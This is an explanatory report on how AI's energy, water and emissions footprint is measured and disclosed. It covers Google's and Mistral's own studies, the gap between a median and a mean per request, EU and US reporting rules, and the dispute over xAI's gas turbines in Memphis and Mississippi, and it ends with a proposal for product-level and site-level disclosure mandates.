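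Industry totals often cover much more than AI. Data centres use about 415 terawatt-hours a year, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and could use 945 by 2030, according to the European Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026). Those figures include video streaming, email and everything else data centres do.

Assessors cannot calculate how much training energy to assign to each request without knowing how many requests the model answers. If training a model took 50 gigawatt-hours and the model then answered a billion requests a day for a year, training would add about 0.14 watt-hours to each request. At 100 million requests a day, it would add about 1.4 watt-hours.

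### Google's figure for one request

In August 2025 Google published the most detailed study by a developer of its own commercial chatbot's energy use. Elsworth and colleagues, all at Google, found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of energy and 0.26 millilitres of water, and caused emissions of 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent.

The researchers measured the power of the machines that served users, which outsiders can't do. The chips accounted for 0.14 watt-hours, the processors and memory around them for 0.06, and idle machines and site overhead for 0.02 each, for a total of 0.24. When the researchers counted only the chips, and only in the most efficient data centres, the result fell by a factor of 2.4, to 0.10.

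The study leaves out training, users' devices and the networks outside Google. It covers only text prompts, so it gives no figure for making an image or a video.

The median in Elsworth and colleagues' study is also unusual. The researchers calculated the average energy per prompt for each model behind the app, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that served the middle prompt. If a light model served 60% of prompts and a heavy one served the rest, the published figure would stay the same even if the heavy model's energy use doubled. The researchers chose the median because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy and would distort an average. That is a good reason when describing a typical prompt, but an assessor who wants the total needs the average and the number of prompts, and the study gives neither.

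The same problem affects Google's claim that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Google attributes most of the drop to better models. Total energy use could still have risen if people sent more prompts, or if the most energy-intensive prompts used more energy than before.

Shaolei Ren, who studies AI's water use at the University of California, Riverside, objected that Google had left out the water that power stations use. Google's paper compares its figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt with an estimate of up to 50 that Ren had helped produce for an older model, but Ren's estimate included power stations. If power stations evaporate 3 litres per kilowatt-hour, a plausible figure for the US, they add 0.72 millilitres per prompt. The total is then nearly 1 millilitre, about four times Google's figure but still far below 50.

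Critics also objected to market-based accounting. Using the location-based average instead raises the estimated emissions of the median prompt from about 0.03 grams to 0.09. Both numbers are small, but they matter because a company's total is the emissions per prompt multiplied by billions of requests.

Google's study is still far better than the usual company statement. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours, but didn't explain what the figure included or how OpenAI had measured it.

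### Mistral's figure for one model

In July 2025, the French developer Mistral published a life-cycle analysis of its model Mistral Large 2. This kind of study tries to count every stage from making the hardware onwards. According to Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI*, the company worked with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environmental agency, and two other consultancies reviewed the results.

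By January 2025 the model had caused emissions of 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 281,000 cubic metres of water, according to ITPro's *Mistral's new sustainability tracker tool shows the impact AI has*. TechSpot's *How much pollution does AI create?* attributes 85.5% of the emissions and 91% of the water to training and use. The remaining emissions, nearly 3,000 tonnes, came from other stages, such as making the hardware, and a study of electricity alone would not count them.

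Mistral combined training and use in these totals, so readers can't tell how much each contributed. The period they cover is also unclear. TechSpot describes it as 18 months of operation, but Mistral had released the model only six months earlier, so the period presumably includes development. Mistral called the analysis a rough estimate, according to The Decoder's *Mistral AI publishes the first comprehensive life cycle assessment*.

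Mistral also estimated that a 400-token answer, roughly a page of text, caused 1.14 grams of emissions and used 45 millilitres of water. That is 38 times Google's figure for emissions and 173 times its figure for water. But the two companies included different things in their estimates, and Google's median prompt may have had a much shorter answer, so customers can't use these two studies to choose the less harmful product.

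### From a median to a yearly total

Suppose a chatbot receives a billion requests a day and each uses Google's median of 0.24 watt-hours. The yearly total is

0.24 × 1,000,000,000 × 365 = 87.6 billion watt-hours, or 87.6 gigawatt-hours.

This equals a constant demand of 10 megawatts. Now suppose that 5% of requests, such as long research or programming tasks, use 50 times as much, or 12 watt-hours each. The median is still 0.24, because the middle request is still an ordinary one, but the mean rises to

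0.95 × 0.24 + 0.05 × 12 = 0.83 watt-hours.

The yearly total becomes about 302 gigawatt-hours. The heavy requests account for 72% of it.

| Share of requests that use 50 times as much | Median (Wh) | Mean (Wh) | Yearly total (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.24 | 88 |
| 1% | 0.24 | 0.36 | 131 |
| 5% | 0.24 | 0.83 | 302 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 1.42 | 517 |

A company could publish the same median in all four cases. The billion requests and the factor of 50 are assumptions, and outsiders can replace them with real numbers only if the company discloses them. Even 302 gigawatt-hours is less than 0.1% of the electricity the world's data centres use, so text requests to one chatbot may be a modest part of the problem. Training, video and AI services inside other products could add much more.

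### What EU law requires

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". The amendments of July 2026 left this duty in place, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. A developer that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for the documentation but must keep it confidential.

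The Act doesn't specify whether the energy figure covers training, use or both, but the Commission can settle this without new legislation because the Act lets it set a method for measuring energy use. The Act requires nothing on water. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the energy requirement unless their models pose a systemic risk. Businesses that build products on a model have no right to the energy figure, so a city couldn't use the Act to work out the footprint of its chatbot.

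A separate law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, covers data centre buildings. Since it was revised in 2023, operators of data centres in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their energy and water use, among other things. The public sees only national totals. Schmidt and Joyner (2026) revealed in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* that Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope suggested an article in early 2024 that would make all information on individual data centres confidential. The Commission added it to the final regulation almost word for word.

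Ten legal scholars told the journalists that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Several cited the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam argued that authorities should decide case by case what deserves protection, as they do for other trade secret claims under EU law. In May 2026, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to scrap the clause (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*).

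Microsoft replied that it supported greater transparency and was taking steps towards it while protecting confidential business information. A Commission official said the Commission had adopted a text that reflected the comments it received. People close to the Commission said it feared that operators would stop reporting if their figures became public. Even with the figures kept secret, only 36% of eligible data centres, about 770, had reported, and the Commission considered only 80% of the data reliable.

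The public will soon learn a little more about each data centre. On 21 September 2026 the Commission proposed a rating scheme, and The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council would have two months to examine it. Under the July draft, described in Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), each data centre would get public grades from A to G for energy and water efficiency. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

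The grades measure efficiency, not total use. A data centre whose computers draw 100 megawatts would get an A for energy with a PUE of 1.15, although it uses 115 megawatts in all. One whose computers draw 10 megawatts would get a G with a PUE of 1.95, although it uses less than 20 megawatts in all. These two labels would mislead people worried about the load on their local grid.

The water grade could be more revealing than the energy grade. The draft gives a G to any site that takes in more than 1 litre of water per kilowatt-hour of computing. In 2024, Google's sites consumed an average of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour and took in more than that, so a site that matched Google's averages would get an A for energy and a G for water.

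The labels also show whether new plants generated a site's clean electricity at the time the site used it, and they include a weaker indicator without this time-matching. The reported data will not be independently checked at first, but the Commission would consider auditing it in a review due by the end of 2028.

Civil society organisations can still influence the minimum standards for data centres that the Commission plans to propose in the second quarter of 2027, by responding to its public consultation before it closes on 14 December 2026. They will face political resistance because the EU wants to triple its data centre capacity within five to seven years. A leaked draft agreement would keep new environmental commitments voluntary, according to Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026).

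### What American rules reveal

In the US, much of the useful information comes from rules written for other purposes. The Clean Air Act generally requires operators to get a permit for a large source of air pollution, and the public can read the application. California's SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in annual revenue to publish their greenhouse gas emissions. The figures cover the whole company, so they don't isolate AI or any one site. Texas requires very large electricity users to tell their utility about their backup generators, but residents don't automatically see this information.

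California's legislature also passed a bill to make data centres report their water use to their water suppliers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 because he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules before the state understood their effects on businesses and consumers.

| Source | What it contains | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act documentation | Energy use of a model | Authorities, on request |
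| EU data-centre reports | Energy and water use of a site | Authorities; the public sees totals |
| EU labels, from 2027 | Efficiency grades for a site | Everyone |
| US air permits | Generators on a site and their permitted emissions | Everyone |
| California SB 253 reports | Greenhouse gas emissions of a company | Everyone |
| Google's and Mistral's studies | Whatever the company chose to measure | Everyone |

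Nobody outside the companies and a few authorities can use these sources to connect a particular AI product with the data centres that run it.

### Working without company data

Outsiders can measure an open-weight model's energy use directly by running it on their own or rented machines, sending it a fixed set of prompts, and recording how much power the machines draw. The result depends heavily on how many requests the machine handles at once. Elsworth and colleagues compare two outside benchmarks of Llama 3.1 70B, one that processed requests one at a time and one that used realistic batches. The results differed sixfold, from about 0.3 to 1.7 watt-hours per request. Testers should therefore report results for several batch sizes, along with the length of the answers and the machine's idle power.

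Google's researchers argue that such tests overstate the footprint of commercial products, which run on better-optimised systems. They are probably right about their own product, but outsiders can't check this for closed models.

Permits and utility filings are more useful for a particular site. A permit application lists the generators and the most they may emit, and a utility may have to tell its regulator how much power a new customer wants. Both usually give an upper limit. A data centre with a 100-megawatt connection consumes 613 gigawatt-hours a year if it uses 70% of that capacity on average, but the filing may not show whether the average is 70% or 40%. Developers sometimes request power for the same project from several utilities, so adding up the requests can count one data centre more than once.

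Public-records requests can produce meter readings, because cities often supply data centres' water. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, a newspaper asked how much water Google's data centres used. With Google's support, the city went to court to keep the figure secret, but gave in after 13 months. The records showed that Google had used about 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water.

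In the EU, AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* argues that the confidentiality clause blocks even formal requests for data-centre reports. A group can instead ask the local water company or planning office for its own records. It should ask separately for emissions from on-site generators, because EU law normally doesn't let authorities withhold emissions information to protect commercial interests.

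Satellite and aerial images can show construction, cooling equipment and generators that no permit mentions. Thermal cameras can show which machines are hot, as they did in Memphis.

### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis

In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened Colossus, a data centre for its Grok models, in a former factory in south-west Memphis, Tennessee. The grid couldn't supply enough power at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines. Nearby neighbourhoods, including Boxtown, are mostly Black and were already close to a refinery and a power station.

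xAI ran the turbines without an air permit. The county health department said that it had no authority over them because they were mobile and would stay in place for less than 364 days. In January 2025 the company applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit that worked with local residents, had the site photographed from the air in March and counted 35 turbines. The mayor, Paul Young, said only 15 were on and xAI was storing the others. The law center then published thermal images from April that showed 33 turbines giving off heat. It estimated from the turbines' specifications that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

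The thermal images were strong evidence against the mayor's account, but a hot turbine doesn't show how much pollution reaches people's homes. In June the city had the air tested at three places on two days and reported no dangerous levels. The law center objected that the tests left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Two days are also too few, because the result depends on the wind and on how hard the turbines are running. Researchers at the University of Tennessee told *Time* magazine that, based on satellite data, peak levels of nitrogen dioxide near the site were 79% higher than before xAI arrived. A peak depends on a few readings, and other sources in the area may have contributed.

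xAI said that it followed the law and would fit pollution controls. On 2 July 2025 the health department granted a permit for 15 turbines until January 2027, with a limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is less than a tenth of the law center's lower estimate, though for fewer turbines. Local groups appealed against the permit.

The NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, announced in June 2025 that it would sue over the Memphis turbines, but the lawsuit now in court concerns a second site, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. That site supplies power to xAI's larger data centre, Colossus 2. The NAACP alleges that xAI unlawfully installed and ran dozens of turbines there, according to Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives the alleged annual emissions as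 more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

In June 2026 the US Justice Department sided with xAI and asked the court to dismiss the case, as Moon (2026) reported in *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution*. The department claimed the power to end lawsuits that private citizens bring under the Clean Air Act. In October Judge Debra Brown let the department join the case but ruled that the department couldn't end the case alone, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it has this power, as Moltzen (2026) reported in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

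On 30 October Judge Brown also rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her reasons: the plaintiffs have a right to sue under the Act, the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan, and citizen lawsuits of this kind are constitutional. Meanwhile, xAI had told an appeal court that the US military relies on Grok for targeting. The court in Mississippi has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law.

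The ruling on mobile sources weakens an argument that other data centres might use, though it applies Mississippi's rules and isn't binding elsewhere. The case also shows the value of citizen lawsuits, which Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) calls a backstop for communities when regulators fail to act. Earthjustice represents the plaintiffs, but events in Memphis support its point. Residents there learned how many turbines were running only because a non-profit published thermal images. A simple requirement to publish operating hours would have given them that information.

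### What a mandate should require

A law on AI's environmental effects should require data for products and for sites, because neither can replace the other.

For each large AI product, the company should publish the number of requests and the mean, median and 99th-percentile energy per request, separately for text, images, video and long automated tasks. These figures should include the energy used by idle machines and cooling. The company should separately report the energy used to train each model and explain how it accounts for failed training runs.

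The operator of each large data centre should record its electricity and water use every hour. The records should separate grid electricity from electricity generated on site, and state whether the water comes from the public supply, a river or the ground. With hourly figures, outsiders can calculate emissions from the grid's actual mix of power sources at the time, and see whether a site draws most water on the hottest afternoons, when the town needs it too. Operators of gas turbines should also publish the turbines' running hours and continuous measurements of their exhaust.

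Hourly data might show competitors when a company is training a new model. Delaying publication by three months would remove most of the competitors' advantage, and regulators could still have the data at once. Information about air pollution should reach the public immediately so that people can protect themselves.

Regulators could then check the two sets of figures against each other. If a company reports a billion requests a day, averaging 0.83 watt-hours each, its product should use about 303 gigawatt-hours a year. If the machines assigned to the product used 500 gigawatt-hours, the company would have to explain the other 197.
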